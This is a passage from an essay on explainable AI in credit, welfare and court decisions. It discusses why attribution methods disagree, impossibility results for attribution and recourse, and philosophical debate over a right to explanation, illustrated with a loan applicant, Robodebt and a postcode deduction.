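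They then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. On the COMPAS data about defendants, they explained a neural network's predictions and compared all 15 pairs of methods. For 10 of the pairs, there were several defendants for whom the features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods disagreed more on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, possibly because it has 20 features and the COMPAS data only seven. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than a tenth of the time. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two other methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

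Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, some from universities and some from industry, which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. A third of the reasons they gave were about the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published, and about another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Fourteen of the 25 had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's finding that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do is based on these 14 people.

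More recent measurements still show the problem. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on credit-risk data. Overall, the two methods share eight of their ten most important features but rank them quite differently. The rankings have a correlation of 0.43, which could easily be due to chance with so few features (p = 0.18). LIME's most important feature, owning a home, ranks eleventh in SHAP.

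An explanation can change even when the decision doesn't. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests the effect of replacing an exact number with a range, as when a lender records that somebody is in their thirties instead of 34. This changed only 0.8% to 5.8% of the decisions, but most cases got a materially different SHAP explanation. SHAP's sampling version and LIME both give slightly different answers each time they run, so some change was expected. The change in the importance of age was larger than this noise in all six conditions tested for SHAP, but in only two for LIME. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps the explanation method fixed and varies the model. It argues that models of different types can make the same predictions and still get different SHAP explanations.

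There are exceptions. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), 27 models of wine quality all had the same top feature in every test case. But that dataset is fairly simple, and LIME tended to pick the same dominant feature for different models anyway.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that many methods calculate different quantities, so we should expect their results to differ. In Ana's case, LIME's formula gives more weight to debt than to income, while SHAP can attribute more of her shortfall to income, depending on the applicant it compares her with. LIME measures what the next thousand would do, and SHAP measures what sets her apart from that applicant. Both are correct, but a letter that just names "the most important factor" could name either debt or income.

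Such conflicts can help an analyst. *XALIGN* (2026) describes a tool that shows several explanations side by side. Agreement between them is some evidence, though not proof, that the result isn't a quirk of one method, while disagreement shows the analyst where to investigate. Weather forecasters likewise become less confident when their models diverge, and if a scientist relies on a poor model, colleagues who prefer another will probably point out its faults.

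Ana receives one explanation and doesn't know that a different method would have given her another, so she can't take the disagreement as a warning. The lender chooses the method and can thereby steer what she believes and does. Sending her all the explanations wouldn't help much if data scientists who work with these methods can't decide between them.

### What attribution methods can't deliver

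Better methods might reduce the disagreement, but some combinations of good properties are provably impossible. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies complete and linear methods, such as SHAP, which give each feature a number for its contribution to the result.

- **Complete:** the contributions add up to the difference between this person's score and the average score of a comparison group. In symbols, φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f.
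- **Linear:** if the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), then each feature's contribution is what it would be if its own function were the whole model.

Three hypothetical lenders all score Ana at 25 and compare her with an applicant who has the same income and a debt of 2. Each lender's score is the sum of a part for income and a part for debt.

| How the score changes as debt rises from 2 | Score at 2 | Score at 9 | Score at 10 | Contribution of Ana's debt | If she pays off 1 thousand |
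|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily | 33 | 26 | 25 | −8 | Gains 1 point |
| Falls until 6, then stays level | 33 | 25 | 25 | −8 | Gains nothing |
| Falls until 8, then rises | 33 | 23 | 25 | −8 | Loses 2 points |

All three lenders could truthfully report that Ana's debt lowered her score by 8 points. The contributions have to add up to the difference from the other applicant, so they reflect what the model does from 2 to 10, but Ana wants to know what it does near 10.

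The theorem generalises this. Suppose Ana wants to know which of two ways the model behaves near her, say whether paying off debt helps or hurts, and lets her decide from the contributions by any procedure she likes, even one that involves tossing a coin. Call her lowest probability of being right about any model of the first type Sens, and her lowest probability of being right about any model of the second type Spec. Then:

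Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

If she is right at least 90% of the time about every model where paying off debt helps, her worst success rate among the models where it hurts is at most 10%. She could do as well by ignoring the explanation and answering "it helps" nine times out of ten.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around Ana's value and the comparison group includes values outside the range she is asking about. The second is that, for any model's behaviour near Ana, the family of possible models includes others that behave the same way there but follow different combinations of straight pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

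This result describes the worst case, and a particular lender's model may behave well. The lender could guarantee that more debt never raises a score. That would rule out the last line of the table but not the other two, so Ana still wouldn't know whether paying off a thousand would help. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real data, and found that SHAP was close to random guessing at showing whether to increase or decrease a feature. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but no method they tried was much better than guessing on images.

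Despite the theorem, contributions are reliable if the model is linear, and the model's slope at Ana's own figures correctly shows the effect of a very small change. Somebody with access to the model can also run it many times with different inputs, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once it is clear what people want to know. If Ana's lender had run her application with debts of 9, 8, 7.5 and 7, it would have got scores of 26.9, 28.6, 29.4 and 30.1, and prevented her second refusal.

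### Advice that works and advice that doesn't jump

People might expect advice to work, and to be nearly the same for people in nearly the same position. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no method can guarantee both for every model.

In their terms, an explanation φ(x) is a list of weights that points someone at x in a direction. It is recourse sensitive if, whenever the person could reach some satisfactory position y by moving no further than a distance δ, it points towards one such position:

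φ(x) = α × (y − x), for some α > 0

The method φ is robust if it is continuous, so that a tiny change in x never makes the advice jump. The theorem states that for every δ, there is a continuous model for which no φ has both properties. It assumes that people's satisfaction depends only on the model's output before and after the change, that a change could satisfy some dissatisfied people, and that the possible positions include a line longer than δ. The theorem also covers counterfactuals, since the difference between a person's present figures and the suggested ones is also a direction.

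Van Erven's struggle to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired one of their examples. He never found out what was wrong with the photograph. In a simplified version, the software accepts a photograph if the person is at least 30 units lighter or darker than the background, and applicants can change this difference by up to 40. Somebody who is 15 units lighter has to become lighter still, because getting to 30 units darker would take a change of 45. For the same reason, somebody who is 15 units darker has to become darker still. Somewhere between these two people, the advice has to switch from "darker" to "lighter". If it switches gradually, it passes through zero, and somebody who could have got the card isn't told which way to change. If it switches suddenly, two people with almost identical photographs get opposite advice.

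The sudden switch seems much less serious, because both people can follow their advice and get the card. Fokkema and colleagues agree that the first priority is advice that works. They also suggest ways to avoid the conflict. The railway could give people all the directions that work, or describe the change more abstractly, as "increase the contrast".

Fokkema and colleagues also show that some models avoid this conflict. If people can change any of their features, and a straight line between any two approved positions passes only through approved positions, then pointing everyone to the nearest approved position always satisfies both conditions. Ana's lender approves everyone whose income is at least 30 + debt² ÷ 10, and the approved region has the required shape. The lender could therefore give every refused applicant advice that works and doesn't jump, if they can change both their income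 and their debt. This is often impossible with more complicated models, and Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to arise in most models used in practice.

### Misleading people without meaning to

Ana can lose 2,500 and several months even if nobody wants to mislead her. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) use the term "explainability pitfall" for unintended harm from an explanation, such as leading people to act against their own interests or to trust a system too much. They contrast pitfalls with dark patterns, designs that deliberately trick people. A pitfall can become a dark pattern if somebody notices it and uses it on purpose.

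Their example comes from an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of lava and rolling boulders to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently, and one displayed only its numerical estimates of how good each possible action was. These numbers don't show why one action is better than another, and nobody told the participants what they meant. People with a background in AI thought this robot more intelligent because they associated mathematics with logical thinking, and some expected to be able to use the numbers later. People without that background thought it intelligent because they couldn't understand it. The researchers had presented the numbers in good faith and hadn't expected either reaction.

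The participants had nothing at stake, so the experiment can't show how a refused applicant would behave. But "2 points per thousand" also looks like the result of a precise calculation, and it may be more dangerous than the robot's numbers because, unlike them, it is easy to understand. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that an explanation can unintentionally lead people to believe they understand a model's logic when they don't.

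Ehsan and Riedl doubt that anyone can remove pitfalls completely. They recommend testing explanations on different kinds of people, training both designers and users to recognise the danger, and designing explanations that make people stop and think. They suggest letting people try what-if scenarios. If Ana could enter a debt of 7.5 on the lender's website and see the model's actual output, she would find the surrogate's mistake before she relied on it.

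It isn't always clear whether an explanation misleads by accident or by design. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, divides deceptive explanations into unintentional ones, which result from the limits of a method or from human psychology, and intentional ones, which involve fabrication, concealment or manipulation. She describes a grey area between them, where people know about a method's limits and wilfully ignore or exploit them. To analyse this area, she considers both how far somebody intended the deception and what they did.

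Three lenders could send Ana the same letter advising her to get her debt down to 7.5. The first doesn't know that local surrogates can be wrong. The second knows this but sends the letter without checking, to avoid the effort. The third knows that 7.5 isn't enough and wants her to pay off some debt before it refuses her again. Ana can't tell the three apart, and she loses the same amount of money in each case. Tekkesinoglu argues that auditors and regulators will also find it hard to distinguish strategic misuse from an honest choice of method.

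The difference still affects the right response, since the first lender needs training and the third needs punishing. The second is probably the most common, and it has less of an excuse every year because researchers have widely published the limits of these methods. It could have predicted the second refusal by running its own model with a debt of 7.5 before posting the letter.

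## What the person needs the explanation for

If Ana wanted only to get the loan, the lender could have helped her by trying a few debt figures in its model and sending her one that led to approval. But if a clerk had mistyped her debt, she would need to see the figures the lender used. If she thought the lender was too hard on people with debts, she would need its rule and the reasons for it, and a savings target would not help. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh starts from uses like these to work out what institutions owe people.

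### Informed self-advocacy

She calls these uses informed self-advocacy. It covers having a say in the rules (representation), adjusting what you do to get what you want under them (agency), and getting decision-makers to correct mistakes and unfairness (accountability).

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, an evaluation model that Mathematica Policy Research built to identify poor teachers. The teachers the city fired couldn't find anyone to explain why. Without an explanation, they couldn't object to the measure, teach in a way that would score better, or show that a score was a mistake. These abilities also depend on one another. Spending years qualifying for something makes sense only if you can expect to get an error corrected at the end.

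Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from T. M. Scanlon, who sees them as limits on the discretion of people and institutions. Such a limit has to be a necessary and feasible way to prevent unacceptable results.

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they are subject to hierarchical institutions that they can't avoid.
2. Opaque rules and models threaten that interest.
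3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost, meaning one that nobody could reasonably reject.
5. So people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Hierarchies matter here because the people at the top make the rules and often know little about the lives of the people below, who know little about the rules. A private institution that forces nobody to use it can still be unavoidable if it distributes something people can't reasonably do without. Ana can turn down one lender, but if she needs credit, she has to go to another.

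What an explanation should include depends on what it is used for. For representation and accountability, people need the rule and the main reasons for it. In 2017, the American communications regulator asked the public for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. If it had asked only whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally, many people wouldn't have understood the question or known what to consider in answering it.

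To have agency, a person needs both the rule and facts about causes, by which Vredenburgh means the causes of repaying a loan, not the causes of Ana's refusal. She thinks knowing these causes discourages people from gaming the rules. For example, a university might climb a ranking by building sports facilities that don't make its students any better off, but it would have less reason to do so if it knew what helps students. Facts about repayment wouldn't be enough for Ana without the rule the lender uses. If she put 5 thousand into savings, she would probably be more likely to repay, but her score would stay at 25 because the lender's rule doesn't include savings.

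### Kyle Behm's red score

Someone might argue that people don't need explanations, only evidence that something has gone wrong. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier, but he had received no complaints about his behaviour at work since then. Nobody had given Kyle an explanation, but what his friend told him was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

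Vredenburgh asks us to imagine people in Kyle's position whose fathers aren't lawyers. Most of them would never have complained. Similarly, a woman who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. Until she hears why the employer thinks the score is relevant, she has little basis for challenging the decision.

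Kyle's case supports the need for explanations less clearly than Vredenburgh suggests. Unlike the others, Kyle had a lawyer in the family, so the example could equally show that rejected applicants need free legal advice. She would provide both. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could ring to find out which signature was missing. Her free experts would help people find out such things, and would also argue on their behalf.

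They would also see patterns that no single applicant can see. US officials use a rule of thumb that treats hiring as suspect if a protected group's success rate is 80% or less of the most successful group's. If an employer hires 50 out of 100 applicants from one ethnic group and 38 out of 100 from another, the second group's rate is 76% of the first's, and the employer may have to justify its methods. Those figures don't explain why any particular applicant was rejected, but for discrimination, such evidence comes first and gives grounds for demanding reasons.

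### True enough to use and simple enough to grasp

The claim about tolerable cost raises the question of idealisation. Vredenburgh admits that simple explanations tend to leave out what mattered and that full ones are hard to follow. The lender could tailor each explanation, telling Ana exactly what she can use. But it would then have to collect a lot of information about her, record the details of every decision, and pay somebody to write an explanation for each applicant. So the lender seems unable to afford explanations that Ana could use.

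Vredenburgh answers that the lender should describe its rules at a high level and give the reasons for them, without tailoring anything. If its model is too complex to describe, the lender can keep using it for its better predictions and explain the decisions with the rules of a tested surrogate. She thinks the same approach works for human officials, who share a set of rules but follow their own habits in cases the rules don't settle. A description of the official rules is then only approximately true of what they do, but in her view it can still explain and justify their decisions.

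So the best-known defender of the right to explanation thinks an idealised explanation can satisfy it. But she also thinks false explanations are useless or worse, which raises the question of how much falsehood she can allow.

We can test her answer on the lender example by giving Ana the toy surrogate, the three-line summary of the lender's rule. Under its first line, applicants who owe less than 8 thousand and earn at least 33 get a loan. Ana earns 35, so she might pay her debt down to 7.9 to meet this condition, but she would then score only 28.8 and the lender would refuse her. The summary is more useful for criticising the rule, because it gets the general pattern right. But its last line rules out anyone who owes more than 12, so she might protest against a ban that doesn't exist, since somebody who owes 15 can get a loan by earning 52.5.

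The lender could easily fix the summary for planning by making it stricter: "If you owe no more than 7 and earn at least 35, you will get a loan." This is still a badly simplified account of the lender's rule, because many people who fail the test would also get loans. But nobody who meets the test will be refused, so for planning, Vredenburgh should prefer it to a summary that matches the model more often but sometimes wrongly implies that a person will get a loan.

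Vredenburgh accepts, for the sake of argument, that some systems may be so complex that every short description of them is somewhat inaccurate, and that such descriptions may give people an illusion of understanding. Her response depends on what is at stake. The right to explanation doesn't apply to trivial decisions. An institution that imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to must not use an opaque procedure that leaves them no chance to learn how to meet its rules. An institution that distributes important benefits may explain itself more abstractly, because fair competition only requires that people be equally well placed to understand the rules.

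She also looks at how much a particular society depends on the decision. If poorer people need credit in order to study, a mistaken refusal does more damage, and the explanation should be more personal. If a government made banks use several different scoring models, less would depend on any one of them.

The allowance for benefits seems too generous. If 100 people compete for 10 jobs and all receive the same slightly wrong description of the criteria, 10 of them still get jobs, and perhaps nobody has been treated unfairly. But if every loan applicant received the same misleading formula, many would save for months in vain and nobody would gain. People are seldom equally misinformed either, since some applicants know someone who works at the bank. This objection may not matter for Ana, though, because Vredenburgh notes that American law treats credit as an entitlement and requires reasons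 for each refusal. If Vredenburgh follows the law on this point, the lender's model falls under her stricter standard, and she might not allow the lender to use it at all.

### The Australian welfare debts

Vredenburgh's best example of a general explanation that worked comes from an Australian scheme, often called Robodebt, that sent people notices to repay welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income each fortnight. The algorithm had only annual income data, so it divided the year's income evenly across fortnights, which gave badly wrong figures for people with seasonal or insecure work.

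Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims benefits in the other 13, when she earns nothing. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is $600 a fortnight for somebody with no income and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. She was entitled to the full $600 each time she claimed, so she owes nothing. The algorithm divides her $26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight. On that income she should have received only $200, so it bills her $400 for each fortnight she claimed, or $5,200 in all.

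Campaigns publicised the method, so people could correct such mistakes without finding out how the algorithm had handled their own files. Vredenburgh concludes that accountability doesn't usually require the reasons behind a particular decision, and that a description of how decisions are generally made is often enough.

She writes that the algorithm divided yearly income by 24, but a year has 26 fortnights. This small error is a good test of how much inaccuracy people can tolerate. If the fruit picker relied on the figure of 24, she would calculate a debt of about $5,742, not the $5,200 on her notice. She would still see that the method was unfair to her and could challenge it, but if she used the figure to check the bill, she might also accuse the office of a second mistake that it hadn't made.

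Another high-level description, "We compare the income you reported with your tax record and ask you to repay any excess benefit", would have been much worse. Many officials would call it accurate, but it leaves out the averaging, so the fruit picker could read it carefully and still miss the fault. An explanation meant for catching mistakes can safely omit only the steps where nothing went wrong, and if the office knew which steps those were, it would have little need for people to complain.

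The Australian case was also an easy one, because the faulty step was a division and a short description of it could be exactly true. The case shows that people can hold an institution to account with a general explanation, but not that they could do so with an approximate explanation of a model with hundreds of inputs.

### Whether anybody considered Ana at all

So far, an explanation has been something Ana can use. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, the philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl object to opaque systems for a different reason. They argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system can violate these duties. The duties are partly epistemic, covering what decision-makers should find out and believe, and partly practical, covering how they should act on it.

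On this view, Ana could have a complaint even if she received an excellent explanation, or never wanted one. If nobody at the lender can tell how her debt affected the model's output, then probably nobody there considered whether her debt was a good reason to refuse her. A letter written afterwards can't change that. An idealised explanation might help earlier, if the lender used it to examine the model before relying on it, but then its value would come from what the lender learned.

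It is hard to say how much consideration a lender owes each of 100,000 applicants. A lender that tested its model carefully might claim that it considered them all when it adopted the model. And transparency doesn't guarantee consideration. If Ana has signed a contract for a better-paid job, the short rule ignores it, even if the lender prints the rule on the application form. But a duty to consider each applicant does explain why somebody might feel wronged by a process that no explanation could put right, which is hard to explain if explanations matter only as tools.

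### The case against a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject the right to an explanation in most cases. They consider three popular versions of it: a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (the idea that those in power must justify themselves in terms that citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each version is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get the benefits people want from it. They also see no justification for demanding more of automated decisions than of similar areas of social and natural science policy.

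Vredenburgh's argument applies to any powerful institution, so the complaint about singling out automation doesn't affect it. The claim that explanations aren't the best means does challenge the argument, because it implies that explanations aren't necessary. Robodebt makes this claim partly plausible, since a competent auditor could have spotted the averaging before the office sent any notices. That would have been better than leaving thousands of people to find the mistake themselves. But auditors miss some mistakes, and somebody else has to find those.

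Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Such cases are hard to count, though, because when nobody gives an explanation, the mistake is never discovered or recorded. Even if they are rare, that might not rule out a right. A clerk may seldom type 10 instead of 1, but an applicant can't know it hasn't happened to her until she sees the figures, and showing them to her takes almost no effort. This supports a narrow right to see one's own data, but it doesn't refute their case against broader rights.

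In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz challenge the link between self-advocacy and explanation more directly. They agree that people can use an explanation to advocate for themselves only if it is verifiable and reliable (it tracks the truth). But they argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where decision-makers can't set the criteria in advance and have to discover them.

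For example, a committee hiring a researcher may find out what it is looking for only as it reads the applications, when one candidate has a combination of skills that nobody had thought to ask for. If the committee had to give reasons that every rejected candidate could check, it might fall back on counting publications, and it would probably hire somebody worse. Cordasco and Véliz think that AI systems face a similar trade-off. A general duty to give full explanations would therefore make decisions systematically worse, so the interest in self-advocacy can't support such a duty by itself. When people are owed a full explanation, the reason is legality, fairness or trust.

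This is a problem for Vredenburgh's compromise. She hopes to keep the complex model and explain it with simple rules, but if those rules are neither reliable nor verifiable, they don't serve her purpose. How widely the argument applies depends on how many decisions are really open-ended. Ana's doesn't seem to be. The lender wants to know who will repay, an aim it can state in advance, and if Rudin is right about such data, a simple, checkable rule would probably predict repayment well enough. Choosing a professor or a chief executive is a better example of an open-ended decision, and there the argument seems to justify a serious exception to any general right to an explanation.

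### Accurate models and accurate decisions

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, responds to earlier sceptics who would give up explanations for the sake of accuracy. Buijsman argues that a model's accuracy is weak evidence of the accuracy of the decisions people make with its help. One of the sceptics, London, had argued that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked, and that patients would suffer if doctors preferred explainable systems to more accurate ones.

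He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates, and those who worked with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those who worked with a 75% accurate one.

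It is less clear whether explanations would help. In most of the experiments Buijsman reviews, showing people the important features or a counterfactual made little or no difference. He points out that these explanations also didn't help people predict what the system would do. He concludes that they never made it less opaque, so we can learn little from the experiments about the effects of real understanding. He may be right, but a defender of explanations could dismiss any disappointing result the same way. A study by Spatola is better evidence for him. People solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and gave the others explanations as well. Those who received only answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it when its answers got worse.

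Buijsman adds that institutions improve partly by correcting their mistakes. Ana may agree with the lender about every fact and still think it reasoned badly, but she can't object to reasoning she has never seen. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still led to better results, nobody could object to it on results alone. He would then rely on other values, such as people's autonomy and the legitimacy of power over them.

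This only partly answers Cordasco and Véliz. Most of Buijsman's evidence is about the people who use AI to decide, and explanations that keep a recruiter alert may be of no use to the candidate. But the evidence shows that the drawbacks of explanations can't be measured by comparing two models in a laboratory.

He would keep opaque AI out of decisions that people need to contest. At one health insurer, a system pays claims that it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. A person whose claim fails can therefore get an explanation from the employee who rejected it. Similarly, a tool for doctors who suspect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests, and the doctors make a diagnosis from test results that they understand.

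Ana's lender could copy the insurer by approving the highest scorers automatically and sending the other applications to a loan officer who can't see the score. The officer could then explain a refusal without simplifying the model. This seems an improvement, though an expensive one if most applicants score too low for automatic approval. But if the model favoured one group too readily, members of that group would escape the scrutiny that Ana gets, and nothing in the officer's explanation would reveal it. Cordasco and Véliz would also point out that human decision-makers face the same trade-off between accuracy and explanations that others can check.

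### When a plausible explanation might be enough

All of these writers want explanations partly so that people can challenge decisions. The reason people should be able to challenge a decision affects how true the explanation has to be. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, examine this for courts whose judges use AI, for example to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. They ask what four theories of procedural justice imply about whether an explanation must be faithful to the system or may be merely plausible, and defend a view of their own.

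| Theory | Why a challenge matters | Must the explanation be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, in its economic form | It prevents costly errors | Yes, if that saves more than it costs; otherwise the court may do without |
| Ronald Dworkin's | People have a moral right to a correct verdict | Yes, unless the simpler model this requires would produce more wrong verdicts |
| Dignitarian | Taking part respects a person as a rational agent | No, a plausible approximation is enough |
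| Relational | Having a voice shows people that they count as equals | No, if it is understandable and conveys respect and impartiality |
| Metikoš and Van Domselaar's | People need a voice and a real chance to correct errors | Yes, even at some cost in accuracy |

The dignitarian answer rests on a comparison with human judges. The parties can take part fully in a case by arguing about the reasons in the written judgment, even though the judge's mood or upbringing may have influenced the verdict. The court still couldn't invent those reasons from nothing. On this view, an explanation of an AI system would only have to give the parties something they could debate equally well.

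This seems too lenient towards the court. Suppose a system rates a prisoner as dangerous because of where he used to live, but the plausible explanation he receives is about his age. He may spend his whole hearing arguing that men of his age seldom reoffend. Letting him do this doesn't seem to respect him as a rational agent, since he would stop if he knew the real reason for his rating.

The relational theory allows even more, because its defenders think an authority can show it is trustworthy by making people feel that it cares about them and wants to be fair, which doesn't necessarily require honesty. Metikoš and Van Domselaar warn that a court could send a friendly, readable explanation that leaves people feeling heard while a discriminatory system carries on as before. They call such explanations "procedural sedatives". They keep the theory's concern for people who have little money,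 time or knowledge, but argue that these people, above all, need explanations that let them find real errors.

They admit that most litigants and their lawyers can't audit an AI system, and they want the justice system to help people challenge one, much as Vredenburgh would provide free experts. They also hope that well-informed litigants will improve verdicts enough to make up for some of the accuracy lost by using a simpler model. Nobody knows whether that would happen. But without that help, a faithful explanation that a litigant can't use will do no more for him than a plausible one.

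Ana has no hearing to attend, but what the explanation must get right also depends on what she wants to do with it. "Get your debt down to 7" is good advice, but it wouldn't help her find a typing error in her data. A printout of the data would show the error but not whether the lender discriminates, which she couldn't discover from her own case anyway. The table below applies to anyone in her position.

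| Purpose | What must be true | What may be idealised |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the outcome | The suggested change leads to a different decision, and the person can make it without spoiling something else that counts | How the model works, and the exact threshold, if any rounding is on the safe side |
| Correcting an error | The data about this person, and every step where a mistake could have affected the result; the exact figures too, if the amount is in dispute | The technical details of steps that somebody independent has checked |
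| Detecting discrimination | The results for each group, and whether the system uses a protected trait or something that stands in for it | The calculation in any one case, and small differences in weight |
| Judging the rule | The system's aim, the factors that count and in which direction, any absolute bars, and the reasons for them | Exact weights and rare exceptions, if they wouldn't change a reasonable person's view of the rule |

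## Whether the reasons given must be the ones that produced the decision

People who want to correct an error or detect discrimination need some facts about how the lender decided. But a decision can also be right for reasons that played no part in reaching it. Babic and colleagues think these are the reasons that matter, and they support this with a comparison to the courts.

### What an appeal judge ignores

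In an American federal appeal, the judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and looks for legal errors. She checks whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too ready to believe the police, but Babic and colleagues, who argue from courts to algorithms, point out that this suspicion has no legal bearing on her review.

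1. An appeal judge assesses the reasons in the opinion, not the trial judge's motives.
2. She is right to do so, because different lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same result, and even the judge who made a ruling may not know its true causes.
3. So what matters about a ruling is whether good reasons support it, not what caused it.
4. The causes of an opaque model's output are no easier to discover than a judge's motives.
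5. So people affected by such a model should ask for good reasons that support the decision, not for the reasons that produced it.

In one of their examples, a judge has to decide whether the phrase "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act covers wetlands. It matters whether wetlands connect to rivers and what the law's drafters intended. Whether the judge personally wants to protect wetlands doesn't make her interpretation any better or worse.

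They allow one kind of exception, in a footnote, where they say that evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would be relevant to the appeal judge. They treat this as an extreme case, but it causes more trouble for the argument than they acknowledge. A bribed judge can write a flawless opinion, and if only the quality of the written reasons mattered, the police would deal with the bribe and the verdict would stand. Yet the loser would deserve a new trial even if the appeal judge had checked every line and found no error, so the problem can't just be that bribery makes legal errors more likely. The bribed judge would have ruled the same way whatever the arguments, so nobody really heard the loser's case, whereas a judge who is fond of wetlands might still change her mind when the arguments go against her.

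Some causes therefore spoil a decision, no matter how good the reasons for it are. The argument works only for causes that resemble a fondness for wetlands more than they resemble a bribe.

### Ben's letter

Ben applies to a lender that uses the same rule as Ana's, except that it deducts 6 points from everyone who lives in one postcode, including Ben. He earns 38 thousand and owes 8 thousand.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Postcode deduction | Score | Decision |
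|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 38 | 8 | 6 | 25.6 | Refused |
| Someone with Ben's finances who lives elsewhere | 38 | 8 | 0 | 31.6 | Approved |
| Ben, if he pays off 4 | 38 | 4 | 6 | 30.4 | Approved |

The lender tells Ben in a letter that his debt was too high. Debt is a good reason for caution, and Ben will get the loan if he reduces his debt to 4 thousand. But the lender allows anyone else with his income debts of up to about 8.9 thousand. Ben's limit is about 4.5 thousand because of where he lives.

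An appeal judge who reviewed only the letter would find nothing wrong with it. The word "motive" can mean either why somebody adopted a rule or which rule they applied. The judge's feelings about wetlands are a motive of the first kind. Ben might not care whether the lender adopted the deduction out of prejudice or because many people in that postcode had failed to repay, but he would still want to know that the rule includes it. Babic and colleagues are right that a machine generally has no motives to discover, but it does apply a rule.

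The fourth step of their argument is also too pessimistic about a question this specific. Although nobody can hold the same trial again with an unbiased judge, anyone with access to the lender's model can change the postcode in Ben's application and see that the score rises by 6. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, recommends tests of this kind for features that shouldn't matter, such as race.

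Ben may have suffered several wrongs. The lender has held him to a stricter limit than other people, and he may now spend 4 thousand to meet it. He also can't object to the deduction, because he doesn't know about it. This last wrong doesn't depend on whether the deduction is fair. Suppose the lender has solid figures showing that people in that postcode repay less often. If he knew about the deduction, Ben might answer that the figures date from a year when the local factory was closed.

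Some accounts of good explanations cannot identify these wrongs. If an explanation only has to give true and useful advice about the next application, the letter meets that standard. Anti-discrimination law may help Ben if the postcode stands in for race, but perhaps not otherwise. Vredenburgh's idea of informed self-advocacy fits these wrongs best, since the letter leaves him without the means to object.

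Babic and colleagues could condemn the deduction itself, because their full account covers how decisions distribute benefits and harms, and somebody might notice how few loans go to Ben's neighbourhood. If the deduction is justified, they have more difficulty saying what is wrong with the letter. But they add in another footnote that a narrative is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads. If they take this seriously, Ben's right to a justification includes a right not to be misled about how the lender decided. That right is a large part of the right to an explanation, which they don't think he has.

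Their position is more convincing if we suppose that Ben owes 12 thousand. He would then score 23.6 without the deduction, so the lender would refuse him wherever he lived, and his debt would be a sufficient reason for the refusal. Lazar would still object. He thinks that fair procedures should protect people from "accidentally justified" decisions as well as unjustified ones, because people who don't know how those in power decide have to allow for the risk that the next decision will be wrong. Ben faces this risk, because if he pays his debt down to 8 thousand, which would be enough for anybody else, the lender will refuse him again.

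Lazar compares a community in this position to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. Such a person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. But Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and often about the whole system rather than each decision. An inspector who could see the deduction and report on it might satisfy him, even if Ben's own letter never mentioned it.

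### Whether judges must believe what they write

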